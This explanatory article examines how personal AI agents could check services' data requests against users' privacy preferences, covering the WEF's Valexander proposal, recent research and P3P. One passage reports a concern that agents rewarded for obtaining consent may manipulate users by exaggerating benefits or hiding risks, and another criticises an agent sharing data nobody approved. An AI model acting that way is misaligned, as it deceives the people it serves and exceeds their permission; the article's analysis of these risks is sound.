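# Personal AI agents and the checking of data uses against a person's stated preferences

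## What a personal agent does when a service asks for data

A personal AI agent is software that carries out tasks for one person across online services, using that person's data and accounts. When asked to book a table, cancel a subscription or sell a car, it opens the websites, fills in the forms and deals with the other party. Most of these services require something before they complete the task, such as an email address, a date of birth or agreement to a page of terms. Under one proposal, the agent would compare each request with the person's stated preferences, then allow it, refuse it or ask the person. This comparison is called a preference check. It could also be run by a data intermediary, a third party that manages organisations' access to people's data on agreed terms.

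The products that make this a practical matter are recent. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it books travel, sends email, fills in forms, negotiates bills and pays at the checkout with a one-time card number that hides the real one. It runs on its own computer in the cloud and keeps working after the person closes the app. OpenAI announced its agents, called dots, in the same month. CBS News, in *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, listed travel arrangements and budgeting among their tasks. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch page, says they can connect to more than 4,000 apps. On December 2 OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on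 a television its owner bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves.

Meta and OpenAI both let people restrict their agents. Users of Meta's Muse choose which apps it connects to, and whether it may only read their mail or also send it. Muse checks with them before it sends an email or buys something, and a separate program on the same machine must approve anything it sends to the internet. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "Custom Rules", in which users set their preferences, and a separate check before dots act. Meta also promises to keep people's conversations with Muse away from its own ad systems. But it lists no setting for what a hotel may do with a phone number after Muse shares it, which is the sort of decision a preference check is meant to cover.

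### Why people cannot decide each request themselves

Companies usually handle such decisions through notice and consent. A company tells people in a notice how it will use their data and treats their agreement as permission, though that permission means little unless somebody has read the notice. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the United States, merely continuing to use a site can count as agreement. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, prohibits a company from processing personal data unless it has one of six legal grounds, the most common of which is opt-in consent.

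In 2008 McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, worked out how long that would take. They measured the privacy policies of 75 of the most popular websites and found a typical length of about 2,500 words. At 250 words a minute, a normal reading speed for someone with a high-school education, that makes ten minutes a policy. For the number of policies they started from Nielsen's count of the different sites an average American visited in a month, at work and at home. They multiplied it by twelve, and then cut the result by about a third for sites visited at work and a quarter for sites visited at home, because people keep going back to the same places. This left 1,462 sites a year. Ten minutes for each comes to 244 hours per person per year, or 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent an estimated 72 minutes a day online. With lower and higher values for both inputs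 the range is 181 to 304 hours. (The paper's closing section prints 201 hours, which does not fit its own table.)

In an online study with 212 participants, McDonald and Cranor timed how long people took to find the company's street address, which was in the last few lines of its privacy policy. The typical time was a little over six minutes. At that rate, even skimming a year's policies would take 154 hours.

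These numbers are rough and old. McDonald and Cranor guessed how to get from a month's sites to a year's, and they offer that guess only as a reasonable starting point. They also assumed that people read each policy once a year and never compare companies. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure, because even a quarter of 244 hours a year is more than an hour a week of reading that most people would get nothing else out of.

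Judging data practices is harder than reading about them. Kochar and colleagues point out that people cannot sensibly weigh the harms and benefits across all the companies they deal with, since many harms appear only after someone has combined the data over time. Consent screens make this worse, because many use dark patterns (designs that steer people towards one answer) and train people to agree without thinking.

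An agent can read a privacy policy in seconds, so the 244 hours of reading are not an obstacle, but each request for data still requires a decision. If the agent passes every decision back to its user, its chat messages become as repetitive as cookie banners. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a restaurant that wants a phone number before it will confirm a table. The agent could ask permission each time, but frequent interruptions lead to "privacy fatigue", in which people stop paying attention and lose the control that the questions were supposed to give them. So the agent has to decide at least some requests itself, based on something the person said earlier.

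### The parts of a data-use request

A data-use request is a service's request to receive or use particular data for a particular purpose. An agent needs a way to write this request down before comparing it with a person's preferences. Researchers often base the written form on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in her 2009 book *Privacy in Context*. The theory holds that a flow of data is appropriate when it fits the norms of its context. For example, a patient may properly share a blood pressure reading with a doctor, but passing the same reading to the patient's employer breaks the norms of medicine.

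Five parameters describe a flow:

- the sender, who passes the data on;
- the recipient, who gets it;
- the subject, whom the data is about;
- the type of data;
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the data moves.

Flemings and colleagues use these five parameters to formally define a request. In one of their examples, a bank asks an agent for part of its user's Social Security number to open a checking account. The sender is the agent, the recipient is the bank, the subject is the user, the data type is a partial Social Security number, and the transmission principle is the opening of the account. If the recipient were a prospective landlord instead, the answer might well change, even with the other parameters roughly the same.

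Flemings and colleagues include the purpose in the transmission principle, and in theory every other condition could go there too. For a working check, it is better to list three of these conditions separately, because a person may object to just one of them and accept the rest of the request.

The agent first checks the purpose of the request. A hotel can use a guest's phone number to tell them that the front desk closes at ten, or to sell them a timeshare. Kochar and colleagues note that companies tend to describe their purposes broadly, with phrases like "improving services". Such a description could cover both calls. Kochar and colleagues would count data as necessary only if the task the user has set requires it. This is a strict reading of data minimisation, the rule that only data needed for the task may be collected, used or passed on.

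Onward sharing covers whether the recipient may pass the data to anyone else, and to whom. Retention is how long the recipient keeps it. Kochar and colleagues favour a default of deleting the data once it is no longer needed for the task, unless the law requires otherwise or the person has asked for something different.

A stated preference is what a person has said about who may use which of their data, and for what purpose. It can be a general rule, an app setting or a past decision. A past decision can also apply beyond the case it was made for. For example, Flemings and colleagues reason that a user who has approved sending their full Social Security number to a bank has in effect approved sending part of it to the same bank for the same account.

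### How data travels when one agent hires another

On the ordinary web, all of a person's requests go out through their browser, so the browser is a natural place to attach a privacy choice. By contrast, the agent a person talks to, which Kochar and colleagues call the orchestrator, often delegates parts of a task to other companies' agents, which can delegate in turn.

Two technical standards carry most of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, such as a calendar or a booking system. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. An agent that offers its services over A2A publishes an "agent card", a machine-readable description of what it can do and how to reach it.

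Kochar and colleagues trace a travel booking through such a system. The user asks the orchestrator to arrange a trip, and the orchestrator reads the user's calendar over MCP to find the dates. It then reads the agent card of a travel company's agent and passes the job to that agent over A2A. The travel company's agent makes the booking through a system it reaches over MCP, and sends the user's name and dates to a hotel's agent over A2A. By the end, the travel company's agent, the hotel's agent and the booking system have all received the name and dates, although the user has interacted only with the orchestrator.

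Each handover in this chain is a separate data-use request, with a new sender and recipient. A preference check at the orchestrator covers only what the orchestrator sends. It doesn't control what the travel company's agent sends to the hotel unless the user's preferences are passed along with the data and the next agent follows them. Neither protocol has a field for privacy preferences, so Kochar and colleagues had to use a general-purpose field in their prototypes. Responsibility is also a problem, because agents further down the chain may have no record of whose data they hold, and the user may not know that those agents exist.

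### A weekend trip

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight and two nights in a hotel for a weekend away. The traveller has stated that the agent may share contact details when a booking needs them, must ask before sending identity documents, and must never let the data be used for advertising. The agent finds a booking service that asks for a phone number, a passport number, and permission to pass the booking to advertisers.

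The service may well put all of this on one form with a single button. The agent has to split the form into separate requests, because the items can have different answers, and then fill in the parts of each request that the service has disclosed.

| | Phone number | Passport number | Booking record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Traveller | Traveller | Traveller |
| Sender | Agent | Agent | Booking service |
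| Recipient | Booking service | Booking service | Advertisers |
| Condition | Booking under way | Booking under way | Traveller's permission |
| Purpose | News of changes to the trip | Airline's identity check | Advertising |
| Onward sharing | Hotel and airline | Airline | Not disclosed |
| Retention | Until the trip is over | Until the trip is over | Not disclosed |
| Preference that applies | Share contact details if the booking needs them | Ask before sending identity documents | Never allow advertising use |
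| Result | Allow | Ask | Refuse |

A phone number is a contact detail, so the agent applies the traveller's preference about contact details, which allows sharing the number if the booking needs it. The airline has to be able to tell passengers about a cancelled flight, so the agent finds the condition met and sends the number. It has allowed only this use, so if the service later wants to ring the traveller about car hire, that is a new request. Even this easy case takes some judgement, because the traveller never said what "needs" means, and web forms often mark a field as required when the company could do without it.

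The agent also has to interpret the traveller's preference about the passport. The traveller mentioned identity documents, but the service is asking only for a number. A sensible agent will treat the number as covered, stop, and tell the traveller who wants it, for what and for how long. The traveller might be asleep or on a plane. In a similar booking prototype by Kochar and colleagues, the agent declines the action if the user is not there to answer. Doing the same here would protect the passport number but may lose the cheap fare.

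The preference on advertising has no conditions, so the agent refuses. The agent holds the phone number and the passport number, and can enforce a refusal of either by not sending it. It cannot do this with the booking record, because the service creates the record during the sale and will have it whatever the agent answers. The agent can only withhold permission, and the traveller then depends on the service to comply. The service might also decline to sell the trip to anyone who refuses.

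When none of the traveller's stated preferences covers a request, as would happen if the service went on to ask for the names of their children, the agent should escalate it by asking the traveller to decide. Escalating too often would tire the traveller, as consent screens do, but an agent that hardly ever escalates is guessing what the traveller wants.

People disagree about who should decide how a service may use a traveller's data. Some would leave the decision to an agent that the traveller trusts (the World Economic Forum's 2022 term is "trusted digital agent"), which would judge for itself whether the hotel really needs the phone number. Others want the traveller to set terms in advance, which the software would simply pass on to every service it deals with. Still others want the law to limit what the booking service may do with the data, whatever the traveller or the agent has agreed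 to.

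## The case for letting a trusted agent decide

The World Economic Forum's *Advancing Digital Agency* makes the fullest argument for leaving data decisions to an agent. The Forum published it on February 15, 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out and before the agents now on sale. Anne Josephine Flanagan, who led the Forum's data policy work, wrote it with a task force of 24 people, including privacy and data managers at Mastercard, Meta, Novartis and EY, academics at Stanford, Edinburgh and Geneva, and an adviser at the European Parliament. Several of them worked for companies whose requests such an agent would sometimes have to refuse.

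One of the 24 was Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford. In Stanford HAI's *Advancing the Case for Data Intermediaries* (2022), King traces the idea to a project on the future of consent that she proposed to the Forum in 2019. That project ended with nine suggested replacements for privacy notices, which King summarised in *Online privacy notices don't work. Here are 9 alternatives* (2021). The task force took up two of them: the data trust, in which a third party manages data for a group of people, and the personal user agent, software that manages one person's sharing preferences. The task force renamed this software the trusted digital agent, and King likens it to a password manager that works on its own.

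The task force started from two familiar problems with privacy notices. People don't have time to read them, as McDonald and Cranor had shown, and they can't foresee what companies will later do with the data. The task force added that street cameras and connected devices collect a growing share of data, and these often have no screen to show a notice on.

*Data intermediaries are key to ensuring digital agency and privacy* (Di Caro and Hillyer, 2022) reports that, at the launch event, Mastercard's Caroline Louveaux described a remedy in which people would set their preferences once and an intermediary would read the notices and decide for them. Allan Millington of EY added that clicking "agree" may give companies a legal basis for using data but is hardly meaningful consent. This is a good point, because critics of delegation tend to compare it with making an informed choice, when the usual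 alternative is clicking a button to dismiss a banner.

The task force also wanted people to share more data. It expected that they would do so if they trusted the system, and it listed better access to personal data among the benefits for business. So the agent is meant both to protect people and to get them to share more data, and these aims conflict whenever a person would do better to refuse.

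### Five ways to give permission

The World Economic Forum task force described five arrangements for giving permission, each of which takes another decision away from the person. The examples all use the traveller from the weekend booking.

Under notice and consent, the traveller agrees to the hotel's terms before the hotel collects anything. Formally, the traveller still decides, but only once, and the hotel relies on that one agreement for every later use of the phone number.

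With transferred permissions, an intermediary takes consents that the traveller gave on earlier, unrelated occasions and applies them to a new service. A traveller who once let an airline keep a phone number may find that a car-hire firm now has it too. The traveller no longer decides whether a new company may collect the data.

Pre-permissioning adds a digital identity, the electronic equivalent of an identity card. The traveller stores general preferences with this identity, and the intermediary applies them whenever a new service asks to use the traveller's data. This is pre-consent, permission given in advance for a class of future data uses. The traveller still sets the rules but no longer decides on individual requests or even sees them. The task force acknowledged that the new uses may be very different from the ones the person had in mind, so the intermediary is inferring consent.

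In the next arrangement, an AI agent infers which permissions the traveller would probably like, so the traveller no longer sets the rules either. If a service asks for the names of the traveller's children and no stated preference covers them, the agent can still answer.

The last arrangement reuses permissions across many chains of data use. The agent infers further permissions from the pattern of its decisions, and those permissions pass to other companies and other purposes. After a few rounds, the agent may be relying on a decision that it based on one of its own earlier decisions. The traveller no longer decides which past choices count as precedents, or for what. The task force called this "a scary and amazing space" and conceded that it might not differ much from a world without data protection. It thought the difference was that the system would retain people's preferences and enforce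 limits based on them, and that an agent could be as cautious as its user.

A strict preference check suits pre-permissioning, where the request can be compared with something the person said. When the agent works out what the person would like, it is partly guessing. The task force also thought that preferences stored with a digital identity raised fewer ethical concerns than an AI agent and could achieve about as much.

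The task force described six models for running the service and found most of them already in use between businesses. A data steward is a person or team that manages how others may reuse data. A digital fiduciary looks after one client's digital affairs, much as a lawyer looks after legal ones. In a data trust, people hand control to a trustee who negotiates for all of them. In a data collaborative, data passes between sectors, usually from companies to public bodies. Members of a data cooperative pool their data and take it with them when they leave, while in a data commons the data stays in the pool. The operator could be a public body, a business or a non-profit, but the task force leaned towards independent non-profits because a business might be tempted to make money from the data itself.

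### Valexander, the model agent

The World Economic Forum task force illustrated its idea of a trusted digital agent with an outline of a prototype called Valexander. There was no code or trial, but the outline is more specific than most of the report.

Valexander would base its decisions mostly on four kinds of information:

- the consents and preferences its user has already given, with their full context (who asked, for what, when and why);
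- the consents and preferences of the many other people it serves;
- facts about its user, such as age, gender and objectives;
- facts about the service, including what it does, what kind of organisation runs it, how it makes money, and what data it needs, when and why.

Only the user's own consents and preferences can support a preference check. Suppose nine in ten of Valexander's other users have given their children's names to booking services. Valexander may predict that the traveller would too, and send the names. The prediction could well be right most of the time, but the traveller has said nothing about the matter, so Valexander can compare the request only with other people's statements. It would then send the names even for a traveller in the middle of a custody dispute, who has good reason to keep them private.

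It would be safer for an agent to treat other people's consent decisions as a reason to stop and ask its user than as a reason to share data. If the agent asked about any request that many others had refused, the worst result would be an unnecessary question. The task force did not make this distinction, and its outline lets the same information support sharing.

Valexander comes with guarantees. The most important is neutrality, which means its income must not depend on the services it exchanges data with. A contract must commit it to serving its user's best interests, and it must be able to explain why it shared data with one service and not another, listing its criteria. The task force admitted that machine learning decisions can't always be fully explained, and in those cases it asked for clear inputs and for someone to be accountable.

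The person has to approve any sharing of sensitive or crucial data, which would include the traveller's passport number, so even the most automated version of the proposal keeps some form of escalation. People must also be able to move to another agent without losing their preferences, just as they can change phone companies and keep their number. Agents would then compete on the quality of their AI rather than on how much they knew about someone.

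Two guarantees are weaker. Valexander should keep the data it shares accurate, or at least grade its accuracy, which is easier for data from the person than for data held by a company. It should also make a basic check that sharing is legal. Under the GDPR, whether a company may reuse data depends partly on whether someone else collected it lawfully, which an agent can't easily find out. The task force expected a third party to do most of the legal checking.

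The task force proposed public rules to govern the agent. Agents would register with an authority, meet precise requirements, and undergo audits and certification. Governments would fine and prosecute those who broke the rules, and the law would define the developer's liability. Users could reset the agent's profile of them and reverse its automatic decisions, along with decisions that others had made as a result. Bodies that the task force called "public-private-people partnerships" would decide when a human must approve, which decisions a user can reverse and how, and which business models count as neutral.

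Services would also have to publish what data they need, when and why, and how they make money. In health care, this could be done through a public register. Such a rule would help with the traveller's booking, where the service didn't disclose how long advertisers would keep the record or whom they would pass it to.

Reversal seems the least dependable of these protections. If Valexander wrongly sends a passport number, its user can withdraw the permission and ask the service to delete the number, but the service has already seen it. The outline leaves the partnerships to decide how reversal would work.

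### What the task force conceded

The World Economic Forum task force noted that most privacy regimes did not allow many of its five arrangements, since consent usually had to be specific and meaningful. It advised organisations, for the time being, not to infer consent that nobody had explicitly given. Following that advice would rule out transferred permissions and much of how Valexander works.

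The task force wanted lawmakers to create a "right to delegate", which would let people pass their data rights to a trusted third party. It cited the proposed US ACCESS Act and the EU's Data Governance Act as early steps. It also suggested that good intermediaries might reduce the need for strict laws in particular industries, though people who prefer legal limits on data use are unlikely to welcome that suggestion.

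The task force also conceded that an intermediary "merely displaces" the main parts of notice and consent rather than abolishing them. Users still have to agree to trust an agent before it can decide anything for them. To do so, they need to understand what it will do, keep some control over it and be able to withdraw, the same things privacy notices were supposed to provide.

Making one careful decision about an agent is still more realistic than reading for 244 hours a year, but a bad decision affects every service the person uses. The task force therefore wanted signing up to feel more like hiring an adviser than installing an app, with deliberate pauses that give people time to think. Its test of whether someone knows enough was whether they would be "neither surprised nor upset" by how their data was used.

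It also listed risks. Agents could hide how data was used, including uses that harm the person. If too many agents reasoned alike, people might have fewer real choices, or feel that they had fewer. At the launch, Louveaux asked which country's law would apply to an intermediary and who would determine its liability. Di Caro and Hillyer record both questions but no answers.

King had already pointed out that any agent serving one person is limited because some harms come from pooled data and fall on other people. Someone who gives their DNA to a genetic database also exposes their relatives, including ones not yet born. A perfectly obedient agent would send the DNA because its user said yes. King proposed moving some decisions, such as those about health data, to groups.

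### How readers received it

The Innovator's *Call My (Digital) Agent* covered the report favorably in launch week, emphasizing digital identity and pre-consent. Its writer, Jennifer Schenker, discloses that she has judged the Forum's Tech Pioneers for 20 years. Others found the idea appealing but underdeveloped.

Biometric Update's *WEF pushes data intermediaries for privacy protection* asked how a company could ever show that it was trustworthy, and why an intermediary would be harder to hack than everyone else. It also asked what would stop an intermediary from secretly serving data buyers, like an estate agent who appears to represent the seller while taking fees from the buyer.

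The complaint about conflicts of interest is only partly fair. Valexander's income may not depend on the services it deals with, and elsewhere the task force proposed certifying intermediaries that have no conflicts of interest and do not compete with the companies using the data. But the task force did not work out who would pay instead. It acknowledged that membership fees might not bring in enough and suggested selling extra services, but it did not estimate what an agent would cost to run or what people would pay for one.

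To guard against hacking, the task force preferred designs without a central database and raised the possibility of encrypting data so that even the intermediary could not read it. It acknowledged that such encryption might prevent some services. Valexander would probably be one of them, since it needs to learn from the consents of everyone it serves. The task force proposed audits, certificates and professional codes as ways to demonstrate trustworthiness, but someone would still have to design them.

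*Will data intermediaries improve our digital experience*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, asked how much a user would have to tell the agent. People will give up on an agent that asks many questions, but with only a few answers it won't know enough to act in their interests. The outline of Valexander lists the kinds of information it uses but not how many questions a new user must answer. Using other people's consents is one way around this problem, which may be why the task force included them.

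Gilbert + Tobin was also right that the task force left liability unresolved. The task force discussed liability mainly for data trusts and recommended arbitration for disputes. It suggested that intermediaries which accept strict duties towards their users might, in limited circumstances, face reduced liability. The firm objected that an intermediary which misapplies someone's preferences should face significant liability whatever its principles. That seems the better view for a personal agent, since its main appeal is that users no longer have to monitor decisions themselves.

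Other readers took the report to propose a digital-identity scheme. The Western Standard, a Canadian news site, said the plan would centralise data on people's social media, taxes, voting, health care and purchases in "globally positioned central databases". Keesing Technologies' *World Economic Forum shares vision of safe global ID system*, on an identity-industry site, also described intermediaries as part of a global digital identity scheme.

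The text does not support the claim about databases. The Western Standard's list closely matches a diagram, reprinted from an earlier Forum publication, showing where people use some form of identity, such as banks, clinics and tax offices. The diagram is not a list of data to collect in one place, and the task force recommended decentralised models that do not rely on a central database. The digital-identity chapter takes up four of the report's 46 pages.

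But these readers had grounds for making the connection. Pre-permissioning attaches a person's consents to a digital identity, which the task force described as a possible "key" to the whole arrangement. The task force also considered a public "super-intermediary" that would set the national standard for data, but warned that people who distrusted their government might not use one. The fear that a single identity could link everything a person does online raises a real issue, even if the central database is imaginary.

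### The Forum's later work on agents

The World Economic Forum has published a good deal about trust and agents since 2022, though little of it develops Valexander. Its *Digital Trust* (2024) also concerns people's control over technology, but it relies on clear information, protective default settings and ways to get redress. Its closest example to a personal agent is Permission Slip, a Consumer Reports app that asks companies to stop selling a user's data.

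The World Economic Forum's later reports on agents are written for the organisations that deploy them. *AI Agents in Action* (2025) covers how organisations should evaluate and govern agents, and *AI Agents in Action* (2026) covers how they should authorise them. The 2026 playbook proposes a written profile for each use of an agent, which sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. These categories are close to the allow, ask and refuse of a preference check, but the organisation sets them rather than the person whose data is at stake.

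Some of the playbook would carry over to personal agents. When one agent calls on another, the second may do only what both have permission to do, and no agent can pass on authority it does not hold. In a travel booking, the travel company's agent could then let a hotel advertise to the traveller only if the traveller's own agent had the authority to permit advertising. The playbook also warns that people who supervise busy agents get tired and start approving things out of habit, which is another form of consent fatigue.

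Identity has also come back, for a different reason. *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034* (Ayers, 2026), published on the Forum's website, proposes a "Know Your Agent" system modelled on banks' checks on their customers. A shop would verify who an agent is, what it may do and for whom, and every agent would have a verified human or organisation behind it. Ayers runs Socure, an identity verification company, and so has an interest in the proposal. Still, a shop does need some way to tell a customer's agent from an impostor, and verified identity is an obvious candidate.

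### How researchers argue the case now

Language models have removed one obstacle the task force faced in 2022, because software can now read a privacy policy and discuss it with its user. The newer proposals would also let the agent decide less.

*The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes an agent that would handle routine consent choices and escalate the uncertain or risky ones to the user. This is meant as a middle way between deciding everything oneself, which most people won't do, and full automation, which can go wrong without anyone noticing. The paper, by a researcher at Leipzig University, presents a design but no experiment.

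The agent begins with a short self-assessment of how much its user knows and cares about privacy, because new users abandon products that require a long questionnaire. It uses the answers to assign the user a profile. For an "Unconcerned" user, the agent might accept analytics cookies on news sites, while for a "Fundamentalist" it would reject all third-party tracking. It can then adjust the profile based on what the user does.

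When a website asks for consent, a language model uses the framework of contextual integrity to extract from the site's privacy policy who gets which data and under what conditions. The agent compares this with the user's profile and estimates how reliable its reading is, for example by checking whether repeated readings agree. If the policy is vague or contradictory, the agent refers the decision to the user and explains what is unclear and why it matters to them. If even the minimum consent carries an unacceptable risk, it warns the user and suggests a different site. Users can look up the reasons for any decision and override it.

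This partly answers Gilbert + Tobin's question about how much users must tell the agent. But the agent is guessing preferences from a user's type, and someone who cares little about cookies may care a great deal about their medical history. The safeguard is escalation, which works only if the agent recognises when it can't judge reliably.

The GDPR requires consent to be freely given and specific, so Freiberger presents the agent as a tool that supports the user's decisions, not as a legal stand-in. The user sets up the profile, reviews the important cases and can audit the rest. That description fits the cases the agent refers to the user better than the routine ones, where the agent accepts the cookies and the user may never look. Freiberger leaves open how far such automation can legitimately go and who is responsible when the agent misreads a policy. Companies could also capture the agent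 or write policies designed to fool it.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious version in *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences*. They treat privacy control as an alignment problem, that of getting an AI system to act on what its user wants. The agent starts without knowing the user's privacy preferences and learns them from feedback. Their test case is an agent that makes recommendations in conversation and must decide how much of its user's past it may draw on.

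Zhang and colleagues suppose that every user has a hidden function R(C, a), which gives the value to that user of the agent taking action a in context C. The context consists of the five parameters of contextual integrity. R is positive when the benefit outweighs the privacy risk for that user, and negative when it doesn't. The agent cannot see R, so it holds a range of possibilities and assigns each a probability based on H, the history of their dealings so far. It then takes the action with the highest expected value. When the user gives some feedback f, the agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

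P(R | H, f) ∝ P(f | R, C) × P(R | H)

The agent considers a set of preferences more probable after a reaction that those preferences would have made likely. Suppose it starts out thinking its user is equally likely to guard old conversations or not mind sharing them, and that a guarded user would refuse access 90% of the time and a relaxed user 20% of the time. After one refusal, the probability that the user is guarded rises from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. After a second, it is about 95%, and the agent has little reason to ask again.

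The agent explains what data it would like to use and what the user would gain. The user responds, and the agent updates its understanding of their preferences and acts. It asks again only when a situation is new or it is very uncertain. In the paper's example, someone wants a restaurant for an anniversary dinner. The agent offers to search their past conversations for places they have mentioned, and they decline, so it suggests popular romantic restaurants instead. When the same person later wants a quick lunch, the agent does not search the old conversations or ask to.

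The lunch decision goes beyond what the user said, since the refusal concerned an anniversary. A mistake here would be minor, perhaps a duller lunch. But if the user had agreed to the anniversary search, the same reasoning could have led the agent to read private conversations for a purpose the user never considered. The formula treats these two errors differently only if the user's hidden function does.

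The feedback can also be implicit. The agent might notice that its user phrases questions more vaguely after it mentions something personal, or look at the permissions they have given other apps. Zhang and colleagues even mention physiological signals. Such evidence may indicate what a person wants, but it is not a stated preference, and a user might be surprised to learn that it had counted as one. Demographic traits may not help much either. Zhang and colleagues note doubts in earlier research about how well these traits predict privacy attitudes, and those doubts apply to Valexander's use of age and gender.

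They worry first about manipulation. If developers reward an agent for completing tasks or obtaining consent, it may learn to talk people into sharing data by exaggerating the benefits or leaving out the risks. They suggest rewarding it for describing data uses accurately, whatever the user then decides. Explanations can also reveal private information. For example, an agent that justifies a request by mentioning searches for diabetes products discloses a probable illness. Too many questions would tire people, and a single broken promise could end their trust.

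Freiberger recognises that the agent's knowledge of its user is itself sensitive, as do Zhang and colleagues. Many companies would be interested in a record of what someone hides and from whom. Both proposals would keep the profile on the user's own device where possible, and Freiberger would have the agent store only general patterns rather than a detailed history. Valexander learns from everyone it serves, which is harder to fit into such a design, though Zhang and colleagues suggest techniques that let agents learn from many users without collecting their raw data in one place.

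Zhang and colleagues decided against relying on people to state their preferences explicitly. They argue that people struggle to put their privacy preferences into words and that the questioning can itself be intrusive. Preferences also depend on the task, so people would have to state them again for each new one. Zhang and colleagues would let the agent learn preferences instead, but they want users to be able to inspect what it has learned and check it against their own values.

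## The case for fixed terms set by the person

An agent that learns its user's preferences will sometimes learn the wrong ones, and the user may never notice. Supporters of fixed terms would avoid this by having the person, not the agent, choose the terms. Software then either passes the terms on to the service or compares them with what the service proposes to do. If the traveller wants nobody to use the booking for advertising, the booking service receives exactly that instruction.

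Maeda, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *Puda*, give three reasons to distrust agents that learn preferences. A language model's judgements are partly random, so nobody can rule out that it will disclose something it shouldn't. It also has little information about a new user, so its first guesses will probably be poor. Finally, even people who care about privacy accidentally reveal sensitive information, so an agent that learns from their behaviour may repeat their mistakes.

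A fixed rule is also easier to audit. If the traveller's rule says "never for advertising" and the agent agreed to advertising, anyone who compares the rule with the agent's log can see the error. If Valexander shares the names of the traveller's children because similar users shared theirs, an auditor can only argue about whether the guess was reasonable. But an audit works only if the rule is precise enough for two people to apply it the same way, and helps the traveller only if services obey the rule. Engineers have struggled to meet both conditions since the 1990s.

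### P3P and APPEL

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was the first big attempt. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, began work on it in 1997 and published version 1.0 in 2002. Lorrie Cranor, who led the working group, recalls in *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (2012) that early supporters imagined browsers that would bargain with websites for their users, perhaps winning discounts in exchange for data. The final version left bargaining out because it was complicated to build and companies showed little interest. A theoretical analysis by Cranor and Paul Resnick also suggested that bargaining would push websites towards strategies that did nothing for consumers' privacy.

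In the version W3C published, a website described its practices in a machine-readable file. The file contained one or more statements, each about a set of data. For each set, the site chose from fixed lists of 17 data categories, 12 purposes, six kinds of recipient and five kinds of retention.

A companion language called APPEL expressed the user's side. Cranor, Langheinrich and Marchiori (2002), in *A P3P Preference Exchange Language 1.0 (APPEL1.0)*, set out how a browser would bring the two together:

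1. The browser requests a page.
2. The website's reply points to a file that lists which privacy policy covers which pages.
3. The browser uses the list to find the right policy and downloads it.
4. It compares the policy with the user's rules, one after another, and acts on the first rule that matches.

A rule could tell the browser to load the page, to load it while sending as little information as possible, or to block it. Any rule could also make the browser check with the user first. In plain words, the traveller's rules for the weekend booking might read:

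1. If the site insists on using personal data for marketing, block the page.
2. If the site collects a government identifier, such as a passport number, ask me before loading the page.
3. If the site collects contact details only to complete this booking, load the page.
4. In all other cases, ask me, and send as little as possible if I say yes.

These rules would not do what the traveller wants. APPEL produced one answer for a whole policy, but the traveller has three: yes to the phone number, no to the advertising, and a question about the passport. If the booking service required advertising, the first rule would block the page and the traveller could not book the flight there.

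The third rule has a less obvious fault, which is that it can accept a policy when only one of the policy's statements matches. Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues (2003) showed that rules for accepting a policy could have this fault in *An XPath-based Preference Language for P3P*, using the example of a user called Jack who accepts only two purposes. A site passes Jack's rule if its first statement lists one of those purposes, even if its second lists telemarketing. The traveller's third rule would likewise accept a site whose policy listed the phone number for the booking in one statement and for building a profile in the next.

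To be safe, a user had to list every unacceptable purpose in a blocking rule and put that rule first. Even then, a site could define a new purpose, such as "telemarketing-home", which would get past the list unless the rule blocked all such additions. Agrawal and colleagues at IBM found several such mistakes in the sample rules W3C had published to explain the language.

APPEL could not express some preferences. Its rules could test only whether a policy contained certain listed values, so the traveller couldn't require the hotel to delete the phone number within a month. The rules also couldn't test whether the booking needed the number. P3P let a site mark an item as optional, but that left the site to decide which items it needed.

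Agrawal and colleagues proposed replacing the body of APPEL's rules with expressions from XPath, an existing language for searching structured documents. Users could then state directly what they would accept, but they could not use these rules to check whether a site's policy was accurate.

### Why P3P and Do Not Track failed

Microsoft built P3P into Internet Explorer, and Netscape supported it in version 7, but Firefox, Safari and Chrome never did. Internet Explorer used it mainly to filter third-party cookies, small files that companies such as advertising networks use to recognise people across sites. By default it blocked these cookies unless they came with a satisfactory "compact policy", a string of short codes that summarised the company's full policy. This gave companies an incentive to adopt P3P. According to Cranor, advertising networks adopted it widely, as did about a third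 of the most popular websites.

However, the browser checked only the codes, so a company could get its cookies through by sending codes that had little to do with its practices. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) found errors in the compact policies of 11,176 out of 33,139 websites, or 34%. Some policies used codes that did not exist, some left out required information, and some contradicted themselves. Thousands of sites had copied the same invalid policy, which had circulated as a way around Internet Explorer's filter. Under the browser's default settings, 98% of the invalid policies got their cookies through.

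The 34% is a minimum because Leon and colleagues checked only for errors within the codes, not whether the codes matched what the companies did. The full P3P policies were unreliable too. In *P3P Deployment on Websites*, Cranor and Egelman found that most of them differed from the same site's written privacy policy, some so much that the two meant completely different things.

Companies risked little by posting false P3P policies. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that the policies were legally binding, and Leon and colleagues believed the US Federal Trade Commission could punish deceptive ones, but it had not done so by 2010. Dishonest or careless companies usually kept their cookies, while honest ones risked having theirs blocked.

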